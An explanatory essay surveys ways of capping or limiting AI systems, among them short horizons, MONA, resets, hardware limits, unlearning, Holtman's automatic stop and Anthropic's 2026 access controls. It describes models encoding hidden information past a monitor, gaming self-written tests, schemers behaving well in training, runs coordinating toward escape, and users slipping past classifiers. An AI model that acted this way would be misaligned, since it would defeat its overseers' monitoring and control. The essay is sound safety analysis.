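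The evidence for the memory assumption is limited. Cohen and colleagues looked at programs that scored above the median on a public leaderboard of learning tasks and found that memory use grew with the size of the task's environment.

Even a benign BoMAI would have an incentive to convince the operator that its answer was correct, whether or not it was. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous, because the operator can discover a faulty answer and try again with more understanding. That seems too relaxed, since an operator who believes a false answer may leave the room and act on it.

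### Short-sighted agents that learned to invest

BoMAI's designers can write its objective as a formula, but developers usually train their systems instead. Training that seems to reward only short-term results can still produce behaviour that brings rewards later.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* with a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's score by half a point now but raises it by one point on the next turn.

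| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gives a higher reward on the present turn, but over many turns, constant defection yields −0.5 a turn while constant cooperation yields 0. The researchers set the agents to learn only from the present reward and therefore expected them to defect. With a plain learning rule, the agents nearly always defected.

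That changed when the researchers added population-based training, which trains many agents side by side. It regularly replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20%, then randomly changes settings such as how fast they learn. Agents in large populations often learned to cooperate. None of them was looking ahead, but the method kept the agents with high rewards, and some of those were benefiting from their own earlier cooperation.

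Even if operators reset an oracle after every answer, the developer could still select for versions that influence later questions. If the developer uses six months of records to compare several versions and keeps the one whose users are happiest, the choice favours any version whose early answers make later questions easier, even though the oracle doesn't remember those answers.

Cooperation also appeared without any selection between agents. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning, a standard method in which the agent keeps a running estimate of what each move earns. They again made the agent count only the present reward, yet in three of five runs it went on cooperating about 80–90% of the time. If each move followed cooperation and defection equally often, the estimates would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating. But an agent tends to repeat itself, so it mostly cooperates after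 cooperating, which earns 0, and defects after defecting, which earns −0.5. With these rewards, cooperating has the higher estimate once the previous move matches the present one more than three quarters of the time.

The researchers' remedy, context swapping, moves each agent between copies of the game, so that another agent benefits from its cooperation. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level of the plain learning rule, although cooperation still reached as much as 20% with ten agents and selection at every step.

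The remedy did not work well in a simulated news service where readers' interests drifted towards whatever the system showed them. Population-based training made the system accurate sooner, but it also changed the readers' interests faster and further.

All of these systems were tiny, and Krueger and colleagues deliberately built in the temptations. The experiments show how a hidden incentive can surface, but not how often this happens in large systems.

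### Short horizons for language models

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applied a short horizon to language models. Its method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, changes reinforcement learning to prevent multi-step reward hacking, where an agent earns a high reward through a series of actions that its designers would not want. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error that makes well-rewarded actions more likely.

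Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward plus the rewards that come later in the episode. MONA credits it with

*r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ,

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing the result. The agent can therefore learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer beforehand. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent gains nothing from controlling later states and rewards. It can still gain by fooling the overseer about the present action.

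One of their experiments resembles a reset with a handover note. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash first rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

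Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to pass on an applicant's nationality through the tone of the rewrite. One Welsh applicant had an income barely above her expenses, and the rewrite praised her very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the rewrite warned that she had very little disposable income. The monitor found almost nothing to penalise. Swapping nationalities greatly lowered the model's score, so its decisions depended on nationality.

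The model trained with MONA scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and the swap made no difference. Both versions had the same monitor and rewards. The only difference was that MONA gave the first step no credit for the decision in the second. Erasing the original application hadn't stopped the two steps from developing a code, but removing that credit did.

In another experiment, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, which made bad programs look good. The model trained with MONA wrote programs that scored lower on its own tests but higher on separate, more thorough ones.

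A third task, Camera Dropbox, used a simple agent on a grid. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. The agent can block the camera, push in a second box and score again. Each box earns 1 point and each step loses 0.01, so cheating raises the agent's total score if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents that planned far enough ahead cheated, while agents with a one-step horizon did not.

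*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in a version of this task with a neural network, the network cheated 91.5% of the time under ordinary training and 0.0% under MONA. Heath took these figures from the original project's released results, so they are not an independent replication.

Heath's small trials replaced the perfect approval signal with one that a model had learned. The best of these agents never cheated either, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% in the original experiment. It had trained for only 1,536 steps, while the original agent had trained for about a million, so it may have learned too little to cheat or to do the task.

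The approval signal has to be independent of results. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried letting a frozen model make the decision and basing approval on how that decision turned out. The model being trained soon learned to pass nationality to the frozen one, again using a hidden code.

MONA also can't prevent cheating that fits into a single step, such as writing a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected outputs. It may also rule out excellent ideas that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues mention the Go program AlphaGo, whose 37th move in one game looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, but saw it as preparation for much more capable ones.

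### Goals that reach beyond the episode

Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes a reason for long-term scheming but doesn't guarantee that a model won't scheme. A model can behave in far-sighted ways that its training never directly rewarded. For example, language models trained to predict only the next word produce coherent paragraphs.

Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) distinguishes models that want reward within the episode from "schemers", which do well in training as part of a plan to gain power for themselves or other AIs later. A model can have a different goal from the one its developers rewarded and still score just as well. In Carlsmith's example, a model rewarded for collecting gold coins learns to want gold things in general, because coins were the only gold things it met in training.

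A goal could extend over time in the same way. One oracle might want to be right only on the present question, while another wants to be right on every question it will ever receive. If no answer in training can affect a later question, both behave identically and score 0.6, so training does not favor the first, myopic oracle.

Training could include opportunities for manipulation. The long-term oracle would then use an answer for manipulation, score 0 instead of 0.6, and be trained away from doing so again. This should work on an oracle that takes every opportunity it sees. It may fail on one that recognises training, because that oracle can answer honestly, keep its score, and wait until its operators rely on it before manipulating them.

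The same disagreement came up in the discussion of *Oracle paper*. One reader asked whether the design simply assumed that the AI would cooperate. The reply was that the designers choose the oracle's reward function and can, in theory, make it episodic. This is a fair answer for BoMAI, whose designers specify exactly what it maximises. It is much weaker for a language model, because the developers choose the reward used in training but can't be sure what goal, if any, the model acquires from it.

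A reset doesn't solve this problem, because it restores the weights along with any goal they contain. The model may not need notes to pursue a long-term plan if it can work out the same plan again after each reset.

Resets do help with testing. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith discusses an "honest test", in which the operators give a model a real opportunity to earn reward by behaving badly and make sure it knows this. A model that wants reward within the episode should misbehave. Resets let the operators run many versions of the test from the same starting state without the model learning from earlier ones. But passing is weak evidence of safety, because a schemer has a reason to behave well and stay hidden.

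A model that cares only about the episode can still be unsafe. Carlsmith expects such a model to try to seize control of the process that assigns its reward if it gets the chance. He also points out that the operators can deny it the chance, and that even a schemer can do useful work while they keep it from escaping. This depends on their controls staying strong relative to the AI's abilities.

### Separate runs that act alike

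Even if each run cares only about its own episode and cannot message the others, the runs might still cooperate, because they start from the same state and will tend to make the same choices. Another reader of *Oracle paper* described how this could undermine the counterfactual oracle.

Suppose some answers, if read, make later oracles more likely to go free, perhaps because one escapes and releases the rest. An oracle considering such an answer might reason that earlier runs in the same position probably gave it too. In that case, one of them may already be free and may release the present run just before its operators shut it down. The oracle's choice is only evidence of what the earlier runs chose, not a cause of it, but that could be enough to make the dangerous answer attractive even to an oracle with a perfectly myopic objective.

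We can work out how strong the evidence would have to be. Let ε be the probability of an erasure, and suppose that a correct answer after an erasure and a release during the episode are each worth 1. Let δ be the amount by which giving the dangerous answer raises the oracle's estimate of its chance of release. Choosing the dangerous answer gains δ and loses ε, so it pays if

δ > ε.

A δ of 2% is enough to tip the oracle's choice if erasures happen 1% of the time, but not if they happen 10% of the time. Operators want erasures to be rare so that they can read nearly all the answers, but a weaker correlation can tip the choice when erasures are rarer.

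We don't know whether a capable AI would reason like this. Philosophers disagree about whether it makes sense to choose an action because it is good evidence for something it doesn't cause. An AI that counted only the effects of its own answer would ignore the earlier runs. The reader claimed only that a superintelligence might not ignore them. But a system doesn't need a theory of rational choice to act on such a correlation. The Q-learning agents that Krueger and colleagues studied cooperated because, in their experience, cooperating now went together with having cooperated before.

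Resets probably make this problem worse. Runs with different memories might choose differently, but after a complete reset every run starts out the same, and runs given the same question differ only by chance. Context swapping worked with the Q-learning agents because a different agent had made the previous move. It would do little for identical copies of one oracle, which are likely to make the same move wherever the operators put them. Oracles from different developers should be less alike, though they may still reason in similar ways if they learned from largely the same text.

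## Choosing what to limit: hardware, knowledge, effort or access

Resetting an AI, or rewarding it only for the present episode, doesn't reduce what it can do within that episode. A cap does, and its effect depends on what the developer limits. Running the AI on a slow computer limits every kind of work, while a model that has never read about biological viruses might still be very good at breaking into banks. The developer can also leave the AI as it is and restrict who may use it and for what.

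### Hardware

The most specific figures for a hardware limit come from Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*. They wanted an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can handle roughly the range of problems a person can, to be no more capable than an average person. "Artificial stupidity" was already a name for deliberate mistakes. Video-game designers make enemies miss their first shot, and chatbot programmers add typing errors. Such tricks only hide an ability, since the enemy could still aim perfectly. Trazzi and Yampolskiy wanted to limit the machine itself as well, and recommended:

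- About 10 MB of storage. They call more than 10 GB unsafe, because the system could then keep a copy of Wikipedia and have all human knowledge to hand.
- A short-term memory of two or three pointers to items in long-term storage, based on the finding that people can hold about seven items in mind.
- No more operations per second than the human brain, for which they take an upper estimate of 10¹⁷.
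- Artificial delays, such as 100 milliseconds to process a complex image, and longer for decisions with more options.

Developers often compress today's language models by rounding each weight (also called a parameter) to 4 bits. At that size, 10 GB of storage, which is 80 billion bits, holds a model with 20 billion parameters, and 10 MB holds one with 20 million.

Google's Gemma 3 12B, the open model that kept going for longer with a shortened history, has 12 billion parameters and would take up 6 GB. A general-purpose language model from 2025 therefore fits below the level that Trazzi and Yampolskiy called unsafe. A 10 MB model would be 600 times smaller than Gemma, and no language model of that size comes near general intelligence. The unsafe level is a thousand times larger than 10 MB, and the useful level could be anywhere between the two or above both. The useful level also changes,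 because better training gets more ability out of the same number of parameters.

The paper's units are unclear. It uses "Mb" and "Gb", which normally mean megabits and gigabits, and takes some of its figures from Alan Turing, who counted in binary digits. But its figures for the size of Wikipedia and the price of disk space appear to be in gigabytes, and the price comes from an article on the cost per gigabyte. If the limits are in bits, they are one-eighth the size they would be in bytes, and the larger one holds only 2.5 billion parameters. By the paper's figures, Wikipedia takes up 12 Gb, which is more than the 10 Gb limit.

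A worse problem with the 10 MB recommendation is that Trazzi and Yampolskiy misread Turing. They say he considered 10⁷ binary digits a practical amount for a machine that could pass as human in conversation. In the passage they quote, he says he would be surprised if such a machine needed more than 10⁹, which is a hundred times as many. He mentions 10⁷ as an amount that engineers could build in 1950.

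The limit of 10¹⁷ operations a second would hardly restrain a language model. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it writes, so one with 20 billion parameters needs about 4 × 10¹⁰ operations per token and could write 2.5 million tokens a second within the limit. Trazzi and Yampolskiy recognize part of this problem when they point out that evolution didn't necessarily make the brain efficient, so an AGI might do far more than a person does with the same number of operations.

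Slowing down access to memory is much more effective, because a computer has to read all of an ordinary model's weights to produce each token. Trazzi and Yampolskiy put the speed of a computer's working memory at about 10 GB a second. At that speed, a 10 GB model would produce one token a second, which is slower than most people talk. If theculprit were a hard drive that read 100 MB a second, each token would take 100 seconds. Even this limits only the speed of a single conversation, because the computer can advance many conversations at once each time it reads the weights.

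None of these limits is much use if the AI can rent another computer. Trazzi and Yampolskiy therefore want to stop it from changing its own code, for example by encrypting the code. They argue that it couldn't persuade people to change the code for it, because an AI of at most human intelligence wouldn't be good enough at manipulation. That is hard to accept, because Yudkowsky, with only human intelligence, persuaded most of his gatekeepers to let him out.

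They also suggest building in human biases, and list 14 that might help. An AI with the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long things take, would fail to plan a takeover. One with functional fixedness would use objects only for their usual purposes, so it wouldn't hack anything. The spotlight effect would make it overestimate how many people were watching, so it would behave much the same with or without supervision.

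But people have all these biases, and some people still hack computers and overthrow governments. The biases would also interfere with useful work, since an AI that is bad at planning takeovers would presumably also be bad at planning hospitals. Some biases could work in either direction. Trazzi and Yampolskiy hope that confirmation bias would lead the AI to keep finding evidence that helping humans is useful, but it would strengthen the opposite belief equally well. They acknowledge that some biases cause irrational behaviour and need caution.

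They also acknowledge other weaknesses. Their proposal assumes that the first AGI will imitate the human brain with neural networks. Preventing self-improvement may be very difficult, and may conflict with keeping the AI open to correction. It may be impossible to build a general intelligence under such heavy restrictions, and the method can't produce a safe superintelligence. The broad approach has lasted more than the specific figures. *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy, 2020) presents artificial stupidity as one of two long-term directions for AI safety.

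### Knowledge

An AI can't use a fact that it has never come across and can't work out. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* considers an AI that receives data only about a narrow subject, such as peptide chemistry. According to a summary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Bostrom thought this an uncertain form of control because the data might imply facts that nobody meant to include, or bear on other subjects in ways that people don't understand. A very intelligent AI might also work out a good deal by pure reasoning.

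A table of laboratory results, for example, might reveal how precise the instruments are, and the measurement times might reveal when the staff go home.

Eric Drexler was more hopeful, because much of what we know could have been otherwise and so can't be deduced. As he writes in Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, no amount of intelligence will produce the vocabulary of Chinese or English from sources that have nothing to do with language. "MDL" stands for minimum description length, the length of the shortest description of something. Drexler imagines that developers already have an AI that can design better AIs, but can't see what is going on inside it. They would then:

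1. ask it for the smallest AI that can still learn a wide range of subjects when taught;
2. teach separate copies of this small AI one specialised subject each, and keep a record of everything they are taught;
3. shrink each specialist again, which can remove its ability to learn anything more;
4. reset every specialist after each task;
5. link the specialists into a system that can do useful work.

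The first step removes knowledge indirectly. A dictionary takes up a lot of space and is easy to supply later, so the smallest possible learner won't contain one. Detailed plans for acting in the outside world would also disappear, because anything that doesn't help with learning makes the program longer. The developers wouldn't have to find or understand these plans.

This depends on separating learning from competence. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) develops the distinction further. We call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well. An expert who lost the ability to form new memories would still be an expert. Similarly, a capable AI need not keep learning, and an excellent learner may know almost nothing.

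Drexler's method seems much better at withholding some kinds of knowledge than others. Nobody can deduce a password or the layout of a particular city. But he also counts chemistry as knowledge that an AI could lack, because it depends on physical quantities such as the mass of the electron. Ten digits of that number take up only about 33 bits. An AI that knew the laws of physics and a few such numbers could in principle calculate a great deal of chemistry, given enough computing power. Developers would most like to keep chemistry and biology from some users.

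Drexler accepts that it may be extraordinarily hard to judge what an AI could infer from informal knowledge of the world. He also warns that safe components can make a dangerous system. His own example is a set of specialist engineering programs, in which one talks to the user, others propose and test designs, and a "curator" saves the best designs in a catalogue for later use. The reset in step 4 does not erase this catalogue.

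Still, withholding information from an AI is more reliable than forbidding the AI to pass it on. In 2019 Drexler pointed out that a component can't transfer information it doesn't have, whatever code it uses. In Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment, the model couldn't have hinted at an applicant's nationality if someone else had removed that information first.

Drexler's empty learner has no close counterpart among language models, because they acquire general skills and knowledge from the same body of text. A developer can filter that text before training, using a simple program or another model to check each document and remove those about the dangerous subject.

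Suppose a hypothetical training set of a billion documents includes 100,000 dangerous ones, and a filter removes 99% of those but also 1% of the harmless ones. The model will still learn from 1,000 dangerous documents, and it will lose about 10 million harmless ones. Removing more of the dangerous documents usually means removing more of the harmless ones too, many of them about related subjects, such as the biology that doctors need.

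Alternatively, the developer can train the model first and remove the knowledge afterwards, which researchers call unlearning. For example, the developer can train the model further to answer badly on the dangerous subject and as before on everything else. This costs far less than training a new model. But the further training rewards a change in the answers, which the model can make while keeping the knowledge in its weights.

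To test whether unlearning removed a model's knowledge of a subject or only hid it, researchers can give the same short course of extra training on that subject to the unlearned model and to a model that never had the knowledge. If the unlearned model improves much faster, the knowledge was still there.

A filtered model has no hidden knowledge to recover, so its ignorance should last longer. But somebody can still supply the missing knowledge by pasting a textbook into the context window, connecting the model to a search engine or, if they have the weights, training it on the missing documents. Filtering therefore works best against people who couldn't have found or understood those documents themselves. It does little to stop experts or to prevent a model from causing harm with knowledge it was meant to have.

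By 2019 Drexler was putting less weight on keeping systems ignorant. He argued that a system can know a great deal about the world and still stick to a limited task, and that a translation program, for instance, will translate better with that knowledge.

### Effort

A developer can leave a model's knowledge intact but give it little time for reasoning. Some current products already let users choose the level of effort. Claude Opus 4.7, which the AI company Anthropic released in April 2026, has a new "xhigh" setting that gives users finer control over the trade-off between depth of reasoning and speed (Quartz, 2026). But this setting is for users' convenience, and an effort limit meant for safety would have to be one that users couldn't raise.

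The effect of a limit also depends on what the developer counts. A ten-second limit allows more computation on a faster computer, while a limit of 1,000 tokens stays the same. For an agent, the developer might limit the number of commands it can give before stopping.

The main difficulty is that a time limit short enough to be safe may be too short for the AI to produce an answer, because hard problems take time whether or not they are harmless. Writers on AI containment had recognized this by 2012.

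A limit on each attempt is also weak if the user can make many attempts. Suppose it reduces the chance of finding a way into a particular computer network to 1%. After *n* independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is 63% after 100 attempts and more than 99% after 500. The attacker knows when an attempt has worked, because the network lets them in. A patient who asks for a diagnosis 100 times has no such way of picking out the right answer. Effort limits can therefore harm an honest user more than an attacker. To avoid this, the developer has to limit the total effort that each user can buy, and users may have several accounts.

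An agent restricted to one-hour runs can also get around the limit on long tasks by leaving notes for the next run. The earlier arithmetic on resets showed that a chain of checked one-hour runs can do better than one long run. A limit on steps is much stronger when combined with a reset that also erases the notes.

Developers could also limit how far ahead an AI plans. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) describes an agent that looks only *N* steps ahead when choosing each action, but keeps acting indefinitely. Like the myopic agents described earlier, it never develops abilities that would help only after those *N* steps. Overseers then have less to interpret, and mistakes in its goals about the distant future have no immediate effect on safety. Holtman adds that people could exploit its short-sightedness if they had to fight it. The limit does not make the agent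 less competent within those *N* steps.

A second design of Holtman's stops the agent automatically if any of three things happens:

- somebody presses the stop button;
- *t* > *T*max, meaning that it has run for more than a set number of steps;
- *U* > *U*max, meaning that it expects to achieve its goals too well.

The step limit is there in case the agent's supervisors can no longer act. The last condition guards against a sudden growth in power. *U* is the total reward the agent expects from its best plan, so it rises if the agent becomes more intelligent or acquires more resources. Suppose an agent that makes paperclips normally expects a total reward of 100, and its designers set *U*max at 200. If it thinks of a plan worth 10,000, it stops before taking the first step.

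A simple agent might try to remove these controls, because they reduce its reward. Holtman's agent plans in an imaginary world where the button has no effect on it and the other two limits don't exist, so in its plans it gains nothing directly by protecting itself from being stopped. It then carries out the chosen action in the real world, where all three can stop it.

The agent may still have an indirect reason to block access to the button. In Holtman's example, it considers threatening to kill people unless they help it make paperclips. It predicts that the threat will be more convincing if it blocks access to the button first, because the people in its imaginary world behave as real people would. The agent stops if the plan looks so successful that *U* goes over the limit, but it may carry out the plan if it looks only moderately successful. Designers therefore can't assume that a plan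 is harmless just because its reward is small. The agent might also damage the controls by accident or misjudge the effects of its actions. Holtman concludes that no design can reduce the risk to zero and recommends several independent layers of protection.

### Access

In 2026 Anthropic introduced several limits on access and also tried to lower ability itself. In April the company decided not to release a model called Claude Mythos to the general public because it was so good at hacking, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. A limited group could use a preview version. Soon afterwards the company released a weaker model, Opus 4.7, and wrote in its announcement that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber abilities, meaning to lower them more than its other abilities.

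If the reduction worked, it lowered what the model can do, whoever is using it. We can't tell from the published scores how well it worked. On CyberGym, a test of reproducing known security flaws, the personal blog jcmunera.pages.dev gives Opus 4.7 a score of 73.1% and Mythos Preview 83.1%. The blog calls the difference intentional, but Opus 4.7 is less capable than Mythos in general and might have scored lower anyway. A fair test would compare Opus 4.7 with a model trained in the same way but without the reduction. Opus 4.7 still did well on the test, scoring higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which the blog puts at 66.3%.

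Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 beat its predecessor and two leading rivals on a number of tests in Anthropic's own chart, so limiting the model can't have reduced its general ability too much.

Opus 4.7 also came with software that blocks requests for high-risk cyber work. But the model's improved ability to keep notes in files and use them across sessions, reported in Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards*, worked against any reset.

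For its next big release, Claude Fable 5, in June, the company limited access. Understanding AI reports that, without its safeguards, Fable 5 can hack as well as Mythos. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, looks for requests about subjects such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and the system passes them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Anthropic's most powerful model comes with a kill switch aimed at you* (Toohey, 2026) reports that the company put the share of sessions affected at under 5% and admitted that the filters would sometimes catch harmless requests. "What is protein?" was one request that triggered the switch to the weaker model.

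Some mistakes of this kind are unavoidable when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose the system reroutes 5% of a million sessions, or 50,000. If 100 of the million are seriously dangerous and the classifier catches 95 of those, then 49,905 of the rerouted sessions are harmless and five dangerous ones still reach the strong model. (Only the 5% comes from the company, as an upper limit.)

In August Anthropic rewrote Claude Fable 5's rules for biology requests. In testing, the change reduced the number of these requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards*. Users could now get Fable 5's help with symptoms and laboratory results. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unavailable for some professional research and drug development. The company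 said it was working on giving trusted researchers access.

By then, the weaker model was Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, so requests the classifier caught were going to a newer and presumably more capable model than two months earlier. Rerouting a dangerous request makes it safe only if the second model isn't capable enough to be dangerous, so the developer has to test that model again at every upgrade.

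Rerouting doesn't change the strong model's weights, so someone who disguises a request, splits it into innocent-looking parts or steals the weights can still use its full ability. Limiting a model to selected users has the same weakness, and adds the risk that one of them is dishonest or loses control of an account. Both measures protect mainly against people who misuse the model. If the model itself had harmful aims, it could pursue them with its full ability in any session the classifier let through.

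The company had also planned at first to make Fable 5's answers quietly worse when users seemed to be developing advanced language models. This was artificial stupidity of the kind used in video games, because the model would have kept its ability but hidden it. Critics objected that users couldn't trust such a model and that academic researchers couldn't measure it properly. Within about a day, the company said it would instead openly pass these requests to Opus 4.8.

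| Limit | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | General ability, if the limit is tight | Better training fits more ability into the same space; the AI uses another computer |
| Operations or memory speed | Slower answers | Efficient programs need fewer operations; many copies work at once |
| Built-in human biases | Worse planning and judgement on useful tasks | Biased people can still do great harm; some biases can strengthen bad aims |
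| Filtering the training data | A new training run; harmless knowledge of nearby subjects | The filter misses documents; the AI infers the missing facts or a user supplies them |
| Unlearning | Some loss in nearby subjects | The knowledge stays in the weights and further training brings it back |
| Separate specialists | Much design work; narrow components | The specialists form a dangerous system when combined |
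| Time or steps per run | Poor answers to hard questions | Users make many attempts; notes connect one run to the next |
| Short planning horizon | No long projects | The AI does harm within the horizon |
| Automatic stop at high expected reward | Interruptions when the AI finds a very good plan | A harmful plan has a modest expected reward |
| Training for weakness in one field | Legitimate work in that field | The reduction is too small; further training may reverse it |
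| Passing risky requests to a weaker model | Worse answers to many harmless requests | Users disguise requests; the weaker model is itself too capable |
| Full access for selected users only | Everyone else goes without | Someone misuses an account or steals the weights |

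## Whether any level of ability is both useful and safe

A developer who has decided what to limit must still decide how far to limit it, and there may be no good answer. If *U* is the useful level for the job and *L* is the danger line, the developer needs a cap *c* such that

*U* ≤ *c* < *L*.

*U* depends on the job, while *L* depends on the catastrophe and the defences against it. If several catastrophes are possible, *L* is the lowest of their danger thresholds, so considering another catastrophe can narrow the range of caps that are both useful and safe, but never widen it.

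Suppose an AI scores 50 on an overall scale of ability, and its job is to find flaws in a company's software, which requires a score of 40. These scores and the danger lines below are invented.

| Catastrophe | Danger line with present defences | Danger line with stronger defences | The AI at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal uses the AI to shut down a regional power grid | 45 | 60 | Above the line now, below it later |
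| A novice uses the AI to make a pandemic virus | 70 | 80 | Below both lines |
| The AI escapes and takes control from people | 90 | 95 | Below both lines |

With present defences, this AI is too weak to help a novice make the virus but strong enough to help a criminal black out a region. The developer would have to cap it somewhere between 40 and 45, which leaves little room for error in measuring its ability. If the grid's operators disconnect their control computers from the internet and the line rises to 60, the same AI becomes safe enough without any change. A harder job, with a useful level of 55, would have no safe cap until they did this. The line can also fall, for example if somebody publishes the grid's passwords.

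Placing AI systems on a single scale of ability is a simplification, and Carlsmith warns that it can mislead us in an essay on restraining AI development, written in a personal capacity although he works at Anthropic. Narrow systems, or systems that pursue goals less actively, might provide many of the benefits of more dangerous ones. But he also suspects that people who want to build only such "tool AI" would have to give up more than they hope.

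Separate scores for chemistry, programming, planning, persuasion and other abilities describe a system more accurately than a single score. Suppose a job needs a chemistry score of at least 60, while a catastrophe needs at least 50 in chemistry and 70 in planning. A system that scores 60 in chemistry and 30 in planning can do the job safely, even though its chemistry is better than the catastrophe requires. But if every training method that raises chemistry to 60 also raises planning to 70, nobody can build that system. Much of the disagreement about safe levels is about which abilities developers can raise without raising others.

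### Too limited or not limited enough

In the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies' summary of Bostrom's stunting dilemma, an AI that developers stunt too much becomes just another "dumb" piece of software, while one they stunt too little can overcome the limits placed on it.

This shows that the right amount of stunting may be hard to find, not that it doesn't exist. Ordinary software is also extremely useful, so the dilemma matters only for jobs that ordinary software can't do. Being useful and being dangerous also take different abilities. Designing turbines takes skill at engineering, while escaping restrictions takes skill at something like hacking or persuasion, and an AI that is excellent at the first could be bad at the others.

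Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had drawn a similar distinction in 2012. They thought an oracle limited to a narrow technical subject would be relatively safe if its operators could verify the limit, but that questions about people would require general ability. An AI can predict whether an alloy will crack at −40°C from facts about the alloy, but to predict whether voters will accept a new tax, it needs information about what they fear, whom they trust and how the newspapers report it. That information is much of what it would need to change the voters' minds.

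The condition that the limit be verified is hard to meet with a language model. It learns about alloys and voters from the same text, so anyone who wants a narrow oracle has to show that the rest of its ability is gone. A program trained only on alloy measurements is easier to verify, but it can't read a research paper or discuss what an engineer is trying to build.

### The argument that no weak system is enough

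Yudkowsky thinks no level of ability is safe for the job that matters most, which is preventing other people's AI from causing a catastrophe. In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, he accepts that a weak AI can be safe. But he compares it to a sponge, which is also safe and wouldn't stop another company from destroying the world six months later.

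Yudkowsky therefore thinks the job is to stop everyone else from building an AI that would kill us. He calls a task that achieves this a "pivotal use", or in other versions of the essay a "pivotal act". His example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI. He offers this as a slight overestimate of the power required, not as a recommendation.

1. Soon after one group can build an AI capable of destroying the world, others will be able to as well. Yudkowsky suggests five more within two years.
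2. Ending the danger means stopping all of them, including those who don't want to stop and are about as capable as the people trying to stop them.
3. People can't do this now. If they need an AI to do it, the AI must be able to do things that they couldn't work out for themselves.
4. An AI with that much power over the world is no longer safe merely because it is weak.

An AI capable enough for a pivotal use is also capable enough to be dangerous, so no cap on its ability will make it both useful for that purpose and safe. The builders would have to run an AI that could kill everyone and rely on having designed it not to. Yudkowsky compares such an AI to a nuclear core that melts down unless its operators actively keep it stable.

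He adds that nobody has successfully named a pivotal use weak enough to be safe, and that there is no reason to expect one. People have looked, so their failure to find one is some evidence that none exists. But this is evidence only about a single large act that settles the matter. Several smaller improvements could reduce the danger without any of them being pivotal.

Step 4 depends partly on another of Yudkowsky's claims, that the abilities we want extend easily to tasks we don't want. He argues that nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, because both take the same skill. This is convincing when two tasks need the same skill. For example, a program that can find flaws in a bank's software for the bank to repair can also find them for a thief to exploit.

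AI systems have also gained other abilities separately, including in examples that Yudkowsky himself mentions. He cites AlphaZero, which taught itself to play Go and surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of the game after about a day, as evidence that AI will not stop at human level. He also mentions AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because critics had once doubted that even a superintelligence could solve that problem. Both systems outperform people at a very difficult task without being able to plan actions in the real world.

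Neither a game-playing system nor AlphaFold could stop another company from training an AI. Games and protein structure also suit narrow systems unusually well, because a computer can score a game automatically and scientists had measured the shapes of many proteins before AlphaFold. It is much less clear what data could train a narrow system to end an arms race.

### How little a very safe oracle can do

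In *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, Yudkowsky starts with a safe system and asks what it is good for. In this unfinished dialogue, Alice keeps making an oracle safer until Bob's only remaining objection is that it has no use.

Alice first puts an AI that only answers questions in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with a single radio link to Earth. Bob suggests that it might influence the radio waves through the currents in its circuits. In response, she runs it inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware. Bob then worries that it will manipulate the people who read its answers, so she limits each answer to a few bits and controls the timing, in case the AI uses delays to send a message.

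Bob asks what the AI is for now that it can say so little. Alice wants it to choose the better of two policies for getting the world out of danger from AI. But the operators can't check its choice, and if it has the wrong goals, it could steer them towards a future that suits a hostile AI.

In Alice's final version, the operators choose a theorem in advance. The AI tries to prove it from the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms, a standard foundation for mathematics. The proof goes to a verifier, which outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't. Thermite then destroys the verifier. Bob agrees that this might work.

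This setup might work because it leaves the AI almost nothing to choose. If the verifier has no flaws, the AI can't get a 1 for a theorem that has no proof. It can still withhold a proof that exists, so the operators have to treat a 0 as no answer. If they do, the AI can only decide which true theorems they learn about. The same limits would apply to a far more intelligent AI, so the safety doesn't come from capping its ability.

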